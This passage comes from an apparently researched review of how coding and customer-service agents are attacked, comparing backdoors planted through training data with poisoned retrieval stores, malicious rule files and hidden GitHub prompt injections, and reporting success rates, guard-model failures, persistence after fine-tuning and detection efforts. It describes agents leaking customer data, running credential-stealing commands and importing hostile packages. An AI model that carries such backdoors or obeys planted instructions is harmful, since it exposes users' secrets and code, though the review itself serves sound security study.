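| 25% | 99.7% | 36.8% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 54.6% | 100% | 98.1% |

The backdoor transferred much better in the larger model, but *Kerkoporta* did not find this consistently for its two models. Shop and airline tasks also have more in common than five unrelated software projects do, so these figures may overstate the attack's effectiveness. At the 5% poison rate, versions with 14 and 32 billion weights leaked data in about 99.7% of shop tasks, the same as the version with 7 billion. Boisvert and colleagues give no airline results for the 14 and 32 billion versions.

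None of the payloads in *Malice in Agentland* is code, but a customer-service agent that sends out a customer's address acts much like a coding agent that uploads a password file, since each makes a tool call that nobody requested. The study is therefore decent evidence that a trigger in a tool's output can set off a fixed harmful action, and that this behavior can survive some further training. It is poor evidence about backdoors that make a model write insecure code, because that code has to fit the program around it.

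Even among fixed actions, the payload affects how reliably the backdoor works. When the payload sent the web agent to the attacker's site instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded only 69% of the time at a poison rate of 5%. The agent also completed just 5% of its tasks, whereas it can still finish a task after leaking data. A user would soon notice so many failures.

### The number of poisoned examples

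One person could produce the number of poisoned examples used in these studies with the help of a language model, but the number needed for a backdoor to work varies. In the customer-service tests, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. The attack on the web agent needed 225 to work at all. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of their smaller model with different amounts of clean and poisoned data, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No version with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, and most of those that did had about 1,000 or more.

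Near the threshold, success depends partly on chance. Four of the 161 versions had the same data and differed only in their random settings, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The jump from 1% to 97% in the customer-service tests could be partly due to this variation, so 100 is an unreliable estimate of the minimum.

As in the pretraining experiments with gibberish, adding clean data did not protect the model from a fixed number of poisoned examples, but it did reduce false triggers. Of the 36 backdoored versions trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misfired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of the 27 versions trained on mostly poisoned examples stayed within that limit, so too high a proportion of poisoned examples can make a backdoor easier to discover.

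These counts are a poor guide to how well a backdoor will transfer. In *Kerkoporta*, 240 poisoned examples produced no successes on an unfamiliar project, and 600 produced average success rates of 33% to 63%.

### Guard models missed most of the attacks

A developer might screen the training data with a guard model, a language model trained to flag harmful content. Boisvert and colleagues tested four. When they poisoned the data directly, no guard model flagged more than 7.8% of the poisoned examples. The model that flagged 7.8% also flagged 51.8% of the harmless customer-service examples, because it reacted to the addresses and card details involved in customer service.

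Screening worked better in one case, the web examples from the poisoned environment, where the planted instructions were part of the recorded text. The guard model AprielGuard caught 69.3% of these and raised no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues argue that enough poison would still get through, since about 370 examples would remain and 225 had been enough for the attack to work. This overstates their case a little, because the attack only just began to work at 225 examples, and the lowest number for which they give a high success rate is 454. Their argument is stronger for customer service, where the best guard model caught 20.8% and would have left 158 poisoned examples, more than the 100 that gave a 97% success rate.

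The researchers also used two guard systems to check the agents' observations and actions during the task. For agents from the poisoned environment, the guards at best reduced the leak rate from 91.7% to 84.6% on web tasks, and the rate stayed at 100% on customer-service tasks.

Finally, they tested *Watch the Weights*, which compares a fine-tuned model with its original and looks for unusual activity along the directions in which the weights changed. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. The method needs examples of normal activity for comparison, and the researchers deliberately used the imperfect ones a real developer might have. Better examples might have made the method usable.

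Boisvert and colleagues say the guard models failed because they judged inputs and outputs separately, while the harm lies in an action that the user's request doesn't call for. The results in *SilentCall* fit that explanation. Its monitor checks commands before they run and compares suspicious ones with the conversation. It caught every instance of the one payload tested and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands.

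### Does the backdoor still work after a company trains the model further?

A company that downloads an open-weight model may train it on its own tasks before using it. The backdoor survived such training in *Malice in Agentland*, but mostly did not in a newer study of software agents. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that runs a command to upload a file of credentials, then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean recordings of software work. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 8% for a model with 3 billion weights, 20% for one with 7 billion and 7% for one with 30 billion.

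The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. The longest clean training that Boisvert and colleagues describe for the customer-service agents was about 310 weight updates, compared with 3,000 in the newer study. Only 70 of their 5,000 clean examples were airline tasks, and the rest were general tool-use examples. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they trained the web agents on a clean version of the dataset they had poisoned, and those agents still leaked data every time.

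The trigger's position also mattered. In their main test, Zhan and colleagues placed it at random points in the task. When they moved it to the earliest possible point, the 7-billion-weight model's success after fine-tuning fell from 20% to 2%. A trigger deep in a long task is therefore not always harder to act on than an early one, at least if the trigger's position varied in the poisoned examples.

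Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks did little to remove a backdoor in any of the three studies that tried it. In *Kerkoporta*, the backdoor's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% for the larger. The customer-service agent's rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%, while it completed about ten percentage points more of its tasks. In Zhan and colleagues' main test, no model's rate moved by more than one point. Boisvert and colleagues explain that this training rewards the agent for finishing the task and never shows it the trigger, so it never penalizes the planted action.

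A reliable backdoor can be useless to the attacker if poisoning weakens the agent so much that few companies would deploy it. Zhan and colleagues' largest model acted on its trigger 100% of the time when first poisoned, but the share of software problems it could solve fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, and further training didn't reverse the drop.

Even a backdoor that works 7% of the time can be useful to an attacker who will accept any victim. An attacker targeting one particular company needs the backdoor to keep working on that company's projects, in its harness, and after any further training the company gives the model. None of these studies varied all three at once.

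## How do attacks deliver malicious code through retrieval, and how often do they work?

An attacker who can't influence a model's training can plant a document where a coding tool will fetch it. The model then copies the document's code, uses the software it recommends or follows its instructions. In experiments, success rates have ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the request and what the attacker planted. Planted code examples work far more often when the attacker has guessed what the programmer will ask for.

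### How retrieved text reaches the model

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that lets users download a log file. A system that uses retrieval-augmented code generation handles the request in four steps:

1. It searches a store of code and documentation for entries related to the request. The search program is called a retriever.
2. It ranks the results and keeps the best few, often between one and ten. Some systems use a second, slower model to improve the order.
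3. It pastes these entries into the prompt next to the request.
4. The model writes the function with the entries in view.

The two main kinds of retriever are keyword and dense. A keyword retriever, such as the widely used BM25, scores entries by the words they share with the request. A dense retriever turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers) and typically scores an entry by the cosine of the angle between its vector d and the request's vector q, which is q·d / (|q||d|). An entry similar in meaning to the request gets a high score even if the two share few words.

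The answer is y = M(q, E), where M is the model, q is now the request itself, and E is the retrieved entries. Unlike a backdoor, which changes M, an attack through retrieval changes only E.

Developers often build retrieval stores from public repositories and datasets, so an attacker can publish text there and wait for them to collect it. A coding agent may have no prepared store, but the contents of the project files, bug reports and web pages it opens as it works enter its prompt in much the same way.

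Depending on the goal, an attacker may plant a flawed code example for the model to imitate, a documentation page recommending a package the attacker has uploaded, or a written instruction meant to make an agent run a command. The studies below count an attack as successful when the answer contains the flaw, the answer imports the package, or the agent runs the command, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

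### Flawed examples that the model copies

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, started with 12,053 functions that had once contained a real vulnerability. They put the repaired versions in the store and paired each with a request for code that does the same job. Where a function had no comment that could serve as the request, a language model wrote one. In their first scenario, the attacker knows the requests and plants the vulnerable functions that best match each one. The model sees only the top search result. The table shows the share of answers that were insecure, by the number of functions planted per request:

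| Model | Dense retriever: none | Dense: one | Dense: nine | BM25: none | BM25: one | BM25: nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Llama-3 | 18% | 34% | 37% | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| CodeLlama | 29% | 48% | 53% | 27% | 33% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 25% | 44% | 50% | 28% | 33% | 35% |

According to the abstract, a single poisoned example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code. The 48% figure is for CodeLlama, but 29% of its answers were already insecure without the attack, so the attack added 19 percentage points. The "single example" is one per request, chosen to match that request.

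The dense retriever made the attack stronger because it found the planted code more often. With one planted function per request, it gave the model a vulnerable example for 38% of requests, compared with 5% for BM25. The rise of 16 to 19 percentage points in insecure answers therefore suggests that 40% to 50% of the vulnerable examples that reached a model caused it to give an insecure answer instead of a secure one.

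The BM25 results are harder to explain. With nine planted functions, BM25 retrieved a vulnerable example for only 7% of requests, but Llama-3's rate of insecure answers rose by 11 percentage points, so the retrieved examples can't explain the whole increase. Some of it may come from errors by the judge, a language model that was right in 72% to 84% of manual checks, depending on the programming language.

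In the second scenario, the attacker doesn't know the requests and plants vulnerable code that resembles the most typical functions in the store. Planting one function for every five clean ones, about 2,400 in all, raised the share of insecure answers from 29% to 36% for CodeLlama and from 26% to 32% for GPT-4o with the dense retriever. Even with about 9,600 planted functions, planted code reached the model for only 35% of requests, slightly less often than when the attacker planted one well-chosen function per request.

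These stores contained a finished, secure answer to every request, and often a nearly identical vulnerable one. A real store would rarely hold such close matches, and close matches led to insecure answers most often. When attackers knew the requests, 53% of answers were insecure if the retrieved code closely resembled the request, compared with 28% if the two had little in common.

### A chosen weakness for a chosen task

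Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, tested an attack meant to put a specific weakness into a specific kind of function. They made 85 poisoned functions by reintroducing a weakness into repaired ones and adding a comment that falsely described the code as safe. They mixed these with 12,053 clean functions, so that 0.7% of the store was poisoned. They then asked for code to perform the same 85 tasks as the poisoned functions.

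All 85 planted functions reached the top three results for their matching requests, even when the researchers rephrased the requests. But every request in this test had a poisoned function made for it, so the result is little evidence of how the attack would perform on arbitrary requests. When the researchers tried 50 tasks that the attacker had not planned for, a planted function came up for only 8, and 6 of those answers contained a weakness. Even these 50 tasks involved the same types of weakness as the poison, so a random sample of programming requests would probably have produced fewer hits.

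For the matching requests, the attack succeeded 80% to 93% of the time. The researchers repeated the test with CodeGuarder, a defence that adds security advice to the prompt:

| Model | No defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion weights | 80% | 40% |
| Code Llama, 13 billion | 93% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion | 80% | 60% |

When Gadey and colleagues replaced the poisoned functions with secure versions, Code Llama still produced the target weakness for 25 of the 85 requests, or 29%. The poison therefore added about 64 percentage points, far more than in the study by Lin and colleagues. The attack worked on 79 requests with the false safety comments and 77 without them, so the comments contributed little. The type of weakness mattered more. Unsafe loading of data appeared in only five of ten answers from each model, while code injection appeared in all ten.

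The percentages also depend on which model judges the answers. The main judge found the target weakness in 80% of Qwen's answers without the defence and 40% with it. A second, smaller model found it in 100% and 61% of the same answers. The defence lowered the rate under both judges, but the gap of about 20 points between them is as large as some of the differences between the models tested.

### What security advice in the prompt can do

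*Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group that ran the two-scenario experiment, introduces CodeGuarder. The group first built a separate store of security lessons from past vulnerabilities. Each lesson records what a piece of code was for, what went wrong and how it was fixed. CodeGuarder splits a new request into smaller tasks, looks up lessons for each, and adds the lessons for the five riskiest tasks to the prompt. For instance, a request that involves copying text into a fixed amount of memory might bring up a warning about a function that doesn't check the text's length.

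They tested it on four models with a standard set of security-sensitive programming requests. The table shows the average share of secure answers:

| Contents of the store | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean code only | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Poison chosen for known requests, five items each | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| Poison planted without knowing the requests, one item per ten clean ones | 60.1% | 73.2% |

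For known requests, the paper reports an improvement of 31.53% relative to the starting rate. The share of secure answers rose by 16 percentage points, which still left a third of the answers insecure.

When the attacker didn't know the requests, the poison lowered the share of secure answers by less than one percentage point. This effect was even smaller than in the group's earlier experiment, though the store here contained half as much poison. CodeGuarder helped almost as much with a clean store as with a poisoned one. It seems to make models write more secure code in general, which offsets some of the damage from poison. It doesn't remove planted code from the prompt, and in the tests by Gadey and colleagues, 84 of the 85 poisoned functions still reached the model.

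### Documentation that recommends a hostile package

Most programs rely on packages, bundles of ready-made code that developers download from public sites. On many of these sites anyone can upload a package, but a malicious one does no harm until someone installs it. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) tested whether poisoned documentation could make a model recommend a malicious package. They added text to real documents about popular packages, both to raise the documents' search ranking and to recommend a similarly named alternative. The simulated attacker had access to 80% of a collection of real programming questions, but not to the other 20%, which the researchers used for testing.

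The table shows how often the model's code imported the attacker's package, for six of the 21 package names tested:

| Package imitated | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python, charts) | 67.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| pandas (Python, data tables) | 36.0% | 38.4% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| requests (Python, web access) | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
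| scraper (Rust, reading web pages) | 63.3% | 67.3% | 46.9% | 95.9% |
| rocket (Rust, web servers) | 16.7% | 22.2% | 5.6% | 72.2% |
| uuid (JavaScript, identifiers) | 10.3% | 1.3% | 3.8% | 5.1% |

The abstract reports success rates of over 50% for popular packages such as matplotlib, but only one of the six target models exceeded 50% for matplotlib. Across all 21 package names, the median success rate was 22% for GPT-4o and 14% for both DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Misspelled versions of well-known names tended to have low success rates, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the models' ability to correct typos. Yet a package with "malware" in its name succeeded in 20% to 53% of tests. The rates for that name are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the test probably used only 15 requests.

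For matplotlib, more than seven of the ten documents in the prompt were poisoned on average, but GPT-4o still ignored their recommendation nine times out of ten, so retrieval was not the main obstacle. The researchers measured this retrieval rate with the same retriever they had used to prepare the poisoned documents, and a real attacker might not know which retriever the victim uses. With three other retrievers, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o-mini fell from 36.0% to between 1.2% and 30.2% for pandas, and from 45.2% to between 0% and 12.9% for another popular package.

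The attack worked when poisoned documents made up only a small share of the document store, at most 0.27% in the Python and Rust tests and 2.8% in the JavaScript tests. In a separate test with the matplotlib name, the success rate began to rise when poisoned documents made up 0.01% of the whole store, or 3% of the documents that mentioned matplotlib.

Even when the attack produces the import line, it does no harm until a developer installs the package, and the study assumes that developers install it without checking. Ye and colleagues show with individual examples that the attack can work on the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but they report no success rates.

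### Instructions that a coding agent obeys

Prompt injection can work without any decision by the developer if the agent runs commands by itself. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) placed malicious instructions in rule files, which tell an agent how to write code for a project and which developers often download from strangers. They tested 314 payloads on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, using models such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate ranged from 41% to 84%, depending on the setup, and the commands that worked included some for stealing passwords and sending out data.

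These conditions favoured the attacker. The agents had permission to run commands without asking, and rule files are meant to contain instructions for agents. Liu and colleagues also described each command in neutral technical language. An agent might run some of the commands, such as listing the computer's environment variables, during ordinary work. The results are good evidence that the agents of 2025 didn't reliably question instructions in rule files, but the results don't show how an agent would treat the same instruction in a stranger's bug report.

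An attacker can also put a malicious script in a file that the agent will run as part of its job, much as the Miasma worm did with files that ran when a programmer opened a project. No written instruction is needed. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, tested this with scripts that sent a secret to an outside server, planted in the setup and test files of 20 real software projects. For OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, success depended heavily on what the user had asked for:

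| User's request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The most dangerous request is to run the tests, whereas an agent asked to fix a bug may never run the poisoned file. A developer who ran those tests by hand would presumably have set off the script too, so the 45.5% doesn't measure a weakness specific to AI. An agent could in principle do better than a hurried person by reading the file first, but in one comparison agents warned the user in 31% of installation runs and only 8% of test runs.

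Written security rules made the agents warn users more often but did not clearly reduce the number of successful attacks, partly because some warnings came after the script had run. A newer model didn't solve the problem either. Among the four combinations of agent and model, attacks succeeded most often against Codex with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and least often against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Zhu and colleagues gave every agent full permission to act and did not test agents that need a person to approve each command.

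### How often attackers try this on GitHub

People have tried prompt injection on real projects, but hidden attacks seem to be rare. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed code changes and comments for text that the website doesn't display but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks (about one in 3.3 million items), and another four in the introductory files of two million popular projects. Most hidden text addressed to AI was harmless, such as notes that projects left for their own agents.

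The few attackers often chose their targets carefully. Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted a specific agent that a project used for jobs such as sorting bug reports, and 19 tried to steal passwords or other secrets. In nine, the attacker named the target agent's tools or output settings, which suggests that they had studied the project first. Six sent data to services that security researchers commonly use, so some of these may have been unauthorised tests rather than thefts.

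Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks on five models, away from the real projects. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked when the researchers removed the hidden comments from the text before the model read it. This fix is easy, but it also deletes the notes that some projects use to coordinate their own agents. Thirty-four of the 43 attacks were still in place, unedited, on November 10, 2026.

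The count of 43 is a minimum because the search left out instructions in plain view and malicious scripts in project files, and for the period before June 2026 it covered only a sample of GitHub's activity. The search also can't show how many of the attacks worked on the agents they were written for.

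## How do the training route and the retrieval route compare?

Planting text for a coding tool to fetch usually needs less access than planting a backdoor, takes effect sooner and is easier to undo. A backdoor lasts longer and is much harder for the victim to see. Nobody knows which works more often, because no published experiment seems to have tested both on the same model and the same coding tasks. Success rates can only be compared across separate studies, which used different models and counted different things as success.

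### The nearest things to a direct test

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) appears to provide the missing comparison between the two routes. It tested seven attacks on several kinds of agent, including a coding agent, where the attacker's goal was a destructive operation such as deleting a database. On five open-weight models, the BadAgent attack succeeded in 7% to 10% of the coding cases, while three attacks that poisoned the agent's memory or document store succeeded in 9% to 88%.

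BadAgent began as a training attack, which the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as adding poisoned data while a developer fine-tunes an agent. But Feng and colleagues describe no fine-tuning. They imitated every attack by altering part of the running agent, and for BadAgent they put the trigger into the agent's written plan. A model that has never learned to respond to a trigger is unlikely to act on it, so the low rate isn't evidence that trained backdoors are weak.

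Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024), in *Double Backdoored*, did train their backdoors, but compared them with something other than retrieval. They fine-tuned three code models of about 7 billion weights on some 16,000 programming examples, of which 81 taught the model to add malicious code after a trigger phrase. They then took clean versions of the same models and openly told them, in the prompt, to add malicious code:

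| Model | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | Clean, told to add malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.8% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.7% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 0.5% | 76.9% | 56.9% |

Hossen and colleagues treat the last column as an estimated upper limit for attacks through the prompt. That limit is doubtful for retrieval, because a model might copy a flawed example even if it would refuse to write the same code on request. The column mostly measures how readily each model follows its user's instructions, and GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction 98.3% of the time. Still, the result suggests that, for these fairly old models, a trained trigger was at least as reliable as a direct request.

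Comparing separate studies is risky even within one route. On the same version of Code Llama and the same four types of weakness, Gadey and colleagues report an average success rate of 97% for their own poisoned examples and 67% for those of Lin and colleagues. These two retrieval attacks differ by 30 points on one model, so a similar gap between a retrieval study and a backdoor study is weak evidence that one route works better than the other.

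### Four steps between an attack and any harm

On either route, four things have to happen before anyone suffers harm:

1. The poison gets in. It enters the training data or the document store, or the victim adopts a model that the attacker has altered.
2. The trigger or the planted document is in front of the model when needed.
3. The model produces the payload.
4. Somebody accepts the code, or a harness runs the command.

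The chance of harm is the product of the four chances, where each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(harm) = P(gets in) × P(present) × P(payload) × P(accepted or run)

Most published success rates cover the third step, and sometimes one of its neighbours. The table shows what some of the main studies measured and what they took for granted:

| Study | Poison gets in | Trigger or document present | Payload produced | Accepted or run |
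|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues (web comments) | Estimated | Not studied | Not studied for code | Not studied |
| Hu and colleagues (poisoned pretraining) | Assumed | Supplied in every test | Measured | Not run |
| Tran and colleagues (coding style as trigger) | Assumed | Supplied, plus a count of projects that enforce a style | Measured | Not studied |
| Syros and colleagues (backdoored coding agents) | Assumed | Planted in the project, where the agent had to find it | Measured | Measured, with nobody approving commands |
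| Lin and colleagues (flawed code examples) | Assumed | Measured | Measured | Not studied |
| Ye and colleagues (hostile packages) | Assumed | Measured | Measured | Assumed |

Retrieval studies tend to measure the second step because the search engine is part of the system under attack. Backdoor studies usually supply the trigger themselves, so they don't show how often a real user would supply it. The last step gets the most attention in work on agents, which can act without a person's approval. *QueryIPI* (2025), a study of prompt injection against coding agents, counts an attack as successful only when a malicious command runs.

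Attackers can also target a third component, the search program or retriever, but getting vulnerable code retrieved does not guarantee that the model will write vulnerable code. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, put a backdoor in the retriever and left the code-writing model unchanged. When a request contained a certain common word, the retriever favoured the attacker's ten vulnerable snippets in a store of about 22,000. In one test where the attacker had never seen the store, at least one of these snippets reached the top ten results for 66% of the targeted requests, and GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code for 41% of those requests, compared with 18% without the attack.

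The increase from 18% to 41% probably overstates the effect of the planted code. Li and colleagues also ran an older attack for comparison, and 21% of its answers were vulnerable even though its snippets reached the top ten less than 1% of the time. The planted code therefore seems to account for about 20 of those 23 percentage points. The researchers also assumed that a developer had adopted the attacker's retriever and let the snippets into the store. They did not test whether a programmer would accept the vulnerable code.

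The chance that a backdoor harms a user can be much lower than its success rate, because harm also depends on other steps. Suppose the poison has a 10% chance of getting into the training data, 20% of users ever supply the trigger, a backdoored model produces its payload 90% of the time when its input contains the trigger, and users fail to catch half of the payloads. The chance of harm to any one user is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.9%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured real ones for the whole chain.

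An average of this kind also hides how the harm is spread. Poison in a model's training data exposes everyone who uses the model. With the invented numbers and 10,000 users, there is a 90% chance that nobody is harmed and a 10% chance that about 900 people are. If each of those users instead had a separately built document store with its own 10% chance of taking in a planted text, about 90 of them would be harmed nearly every time. The average is 90 victims in both cases. Real document stores often copy the same public sources, however, so retrieval attacks can also harm many people at once.

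An attacker may have to give up some success at the third step to gain some at the fourth. When Hossen and colleagues disguised the malicious code as part of the surrounding program, the 7-billion-weight CodeLlama produced it 44% of the time instead of 86%, although the rate for StarCoder2 hardly changed. Disguised code should fool more reviewers, but Hossen and colleagues did not test this with programmers.

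### Access, timing and repair

A comparison table needs two columns for the training route, because an attacker who publishes an altered model faces different obstacles from one who has to get examples into someone else's training data.

| | Poisoned training data | Altered model | Text planted for retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to get enough examples into data that a developer will use | An open-weight model and somewhere to publish the altered copy | A way to publish or edit text that a coding tool will fetch |
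| Timing | No effect until the developer trains and releases a model | Works once somebody downloads and runs it | Works once a tool fetches the text, or once its store is next updated |
| Reach | All users of the model whose work contains the trigger | Users of that copy and of models built from it | Users whose tools fetch the text, possibly across many models |
| How long it lasts | The life of the model, unless further training weakens it | The same | Until somebody removes the text or the tool stops fetching it |
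| What the victim could see | The output, and rarely the training data | The output and the weights, which don't reveal the rule in readable form | The output, and the planted text if the tool keeps a record of it |
| Repair | Replace or retrain the model, and find the poison before training the next one | Switch to a clean model | Delete the text and any copies in document stores |

The repairs in the last row don't fix code that programmers have already accepted. If a model has suggested the same vulnerability in 50 projects, someone has to find and fix it in each one, whether the suggestion came from the model's weights or from a retrieved web page.

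A retrieval attack gives an investigator more to start from than a backdoor does. If the tool logs what it fetches, the log will contain the planted example or instruction, and searching for that text may identify other victims. After a backdoor attack, the log contains the trigger, but this could be an ordinary file path or a coding style, and nothing in the log connects it to the harmful output.

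The retrieval route also gives the attacker more control after the attack is in place. Syros and colleagues assume that an attacker who publishes a model gives up all control over it, including who will use it and in which harness. Someone who plants a document can reword it when it fails, aim it at a new target or take it down before anyone investigates. An attacker who uses a backdoor can keep some of that flexibility by having its command fetch a script that they can rewrite, but this works only if the command still runs.

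### Triggers that somebody has to deliver

The two routes overlap whenever a backdoor's trigger has to reach the model inside text it reads. In *Kerkoporta*, the trigger arrives in the result of a tool call, such as the contents of a file. If the trigger is an artificial string, no project will contain it by chance, so after getting the backdoor into the model, the attacker also has to get the string into a file, web page or message that the victim's agent will open. This second task is much like planting a document for retrieval, except that the document needn't contain any instruction.

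A naturally occurring trigger, such as the file path that Hu and colleagues used or a popular coding style, removes that second task, but the attacker no longer controls when the attack happens. A common file path could set off the backdoor during the developer's own tests, whereas an attacker can keep a planted string hidden until they want to use it.

Poison can also pass from the retrieval route to the training route. In Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned environment, recordings of an agent obeying planted text were used to train another model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that developers increasingly rely on recordings of agents for fine-tuning. Deleting the planted text afterwards would protect agents that have not yet read it, but not a model already trained on the recordings.

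### Backdoors that make a model obey injected instructions

A backdoor can let the attacker choose the payload long after training, as in an ordinary prompt injection. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow any instruction that came with the trigger, even if it was in a document and conflicted with the user's request.

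Researchers poisoned 2% of 100,000 fine-tuning examples for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then applied defences that train a model to prioritise its user's request over any instruction in the text it reads. One test used an injected instruction to output a phishing link. After the strongest defence, injections worked at most 0.4% of the time without the backdoor trigger and at least 97.8% of the time with it, on all three models.

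Without any defence, some ordinary injections worked every time on two of the three models, so the backdoor mainly helps an attacker by keeping prompt injection effective after developers add defences against it. When Chen, Li and colleagues reduced the poison for one of the models to 0.1% of the examples, or about 100, the backdoor attack's success rate fell to around 70% with no defence and around 7% with a weaker defence than the one above. None of their tasks involved writing code or running commands, so the results are good evidence that combining a backdoor with prompt injection can work, but not that it would work on a coding agent.

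A backdoor may also unintentionally make a model easier to manipulate without the trigger. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) tested a small Google model with a backdoor that made it reveal the documents it had retrieved. On a set of medical questions, three ordinary injection methods, none of which used the trigger, succeeded 0.2% to 1.0% of the time against the original model and 16.0% to 19.4% against the backdoored one. The paper suggests that the poisoned examples strengthened a general habit of repeating retrieved text. Because the injections asked for much the same behaviour as the backdoor, the result is weak evidence that such a model would also run a stranger's commands.

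### Hidden rules in a customised assistant

A developer can give a coding assistant a hidden conditional rule without changing its model. Services such as OpenAI's GPTs let developers customise an existing model with written instructions and publish the result. Users normally can't read those instructions, so a dishonest developer can include a rule that makes the assistant write insecure code in certain circumstances and help normally the rest of the time.

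Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on four hosted models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*. The attack success rate was 88.7% for cross-site scripting and 57.5% for SQL injection. When the instructions were harmless, the trigger conditions produced the attacker's chosen output at most 7.5% of the time, so the hidden rules caused nearly all of the effect. A language model wrote and refined the rules automatically, for between $0.41 and $23.21 in model fees.

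Users of an assistant with malicious instructions are in almost the same position as users of a backdoored model. They see normal behaviour until the trigger appears, and they can inspect only the output. But the company that runs the platform can read the instructions and remove the assistant without retraining anything. The attack also reaches only people who choose that assistant, one of more than three million that developers have made with OpenAI's service.

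Researchers often call these rules "instruction backdoors", so a paper's title can mislead readers about what the attacker changed. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) groups them with poisoned document stores, as attacks that happen while the model is in use and leave its parameters unchanged. This grouping is more useful to a defender than the shared name "backdoor", because deleting the attacker's text fixes both problems.

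### The nearer threat and the more lasting one

The main argument for treating retrieval as the nearer threat is that attackers have easier access. Chen, Sun and colleagues argue that training-time backdoors are hard to plant in practice because outsiders usually can't reach a large model's training data or process. Anyone can put text on a public website, and people have already tried hidden instructions on real GitHub projects. No one has publicly confirmed a backdoor in a widely used model, although a quiet one might well escape notice.

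Hu and colleagues dispute the point about access. Their attack requires no special privileges, only that the poisoned documents end up in a large web crawl. An outsider could attempt this, but getting in the roughly 500,000 documents behind their reliable results would be very hard. The argument about access is even weaker for altered open-weight models, where the obstacle is persuading people to use them.

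Some people worry more about backdoors because of what happens after the attack succeeds. The backdoor stays in the model from one project to the next, and Syros and colleagues add that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. With poisoned retrieval, the victim can at least look for the poisoned document.

This advantage is smaller than it sounds. A retrieval attacker can plant a new document as soon as someone deletes the old one, and most of the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub were still in place when they checked. An attacker can't adapt a backdoor in the same way, and a change of harness or a long period of further training may stop it working.

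Present evidence suggests that retrieval is the more immediate threat to a programmer who uses a closed model from a major developer in an agent that reads public text. The training route is a greater concern for a company that runs fine-tuned models published by strangers. Its attackers don't need access to anybody's training data, and if one of those models has a backdoor, the harm will be much harder to trace to its source.

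## Can a backdoored model be detected?

A backdoored model can sometimes be detected if the payload is always the same and the defender has the right access. In tests, detection tools have caught most backdoors that produce a fixed sentence or command. There is much less evidence that they can catch backdoors that produce insecure code that changes with the task.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

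Developers usually test a model by scoring its answers to a set of tasks. Such a test can reveal a backdoor only if one of the inputs contains the trigger, which the tester does not know (Bulut, 2026, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*).

Finding a trigger by guessing takes a lot of computation. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested about 24,000 single tokens on each suspect model, with about 150 prompts per token, which meant generating some 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger had the strongest effect in 14 of 28 setups and ranked in the top three in 17. But the researchers had ensured that the trigger was on the list, and they knew which bad behaviour to look for and where in the prompt to put each token. Testing every two-token trigger from the same list would involve 576 million combinations.

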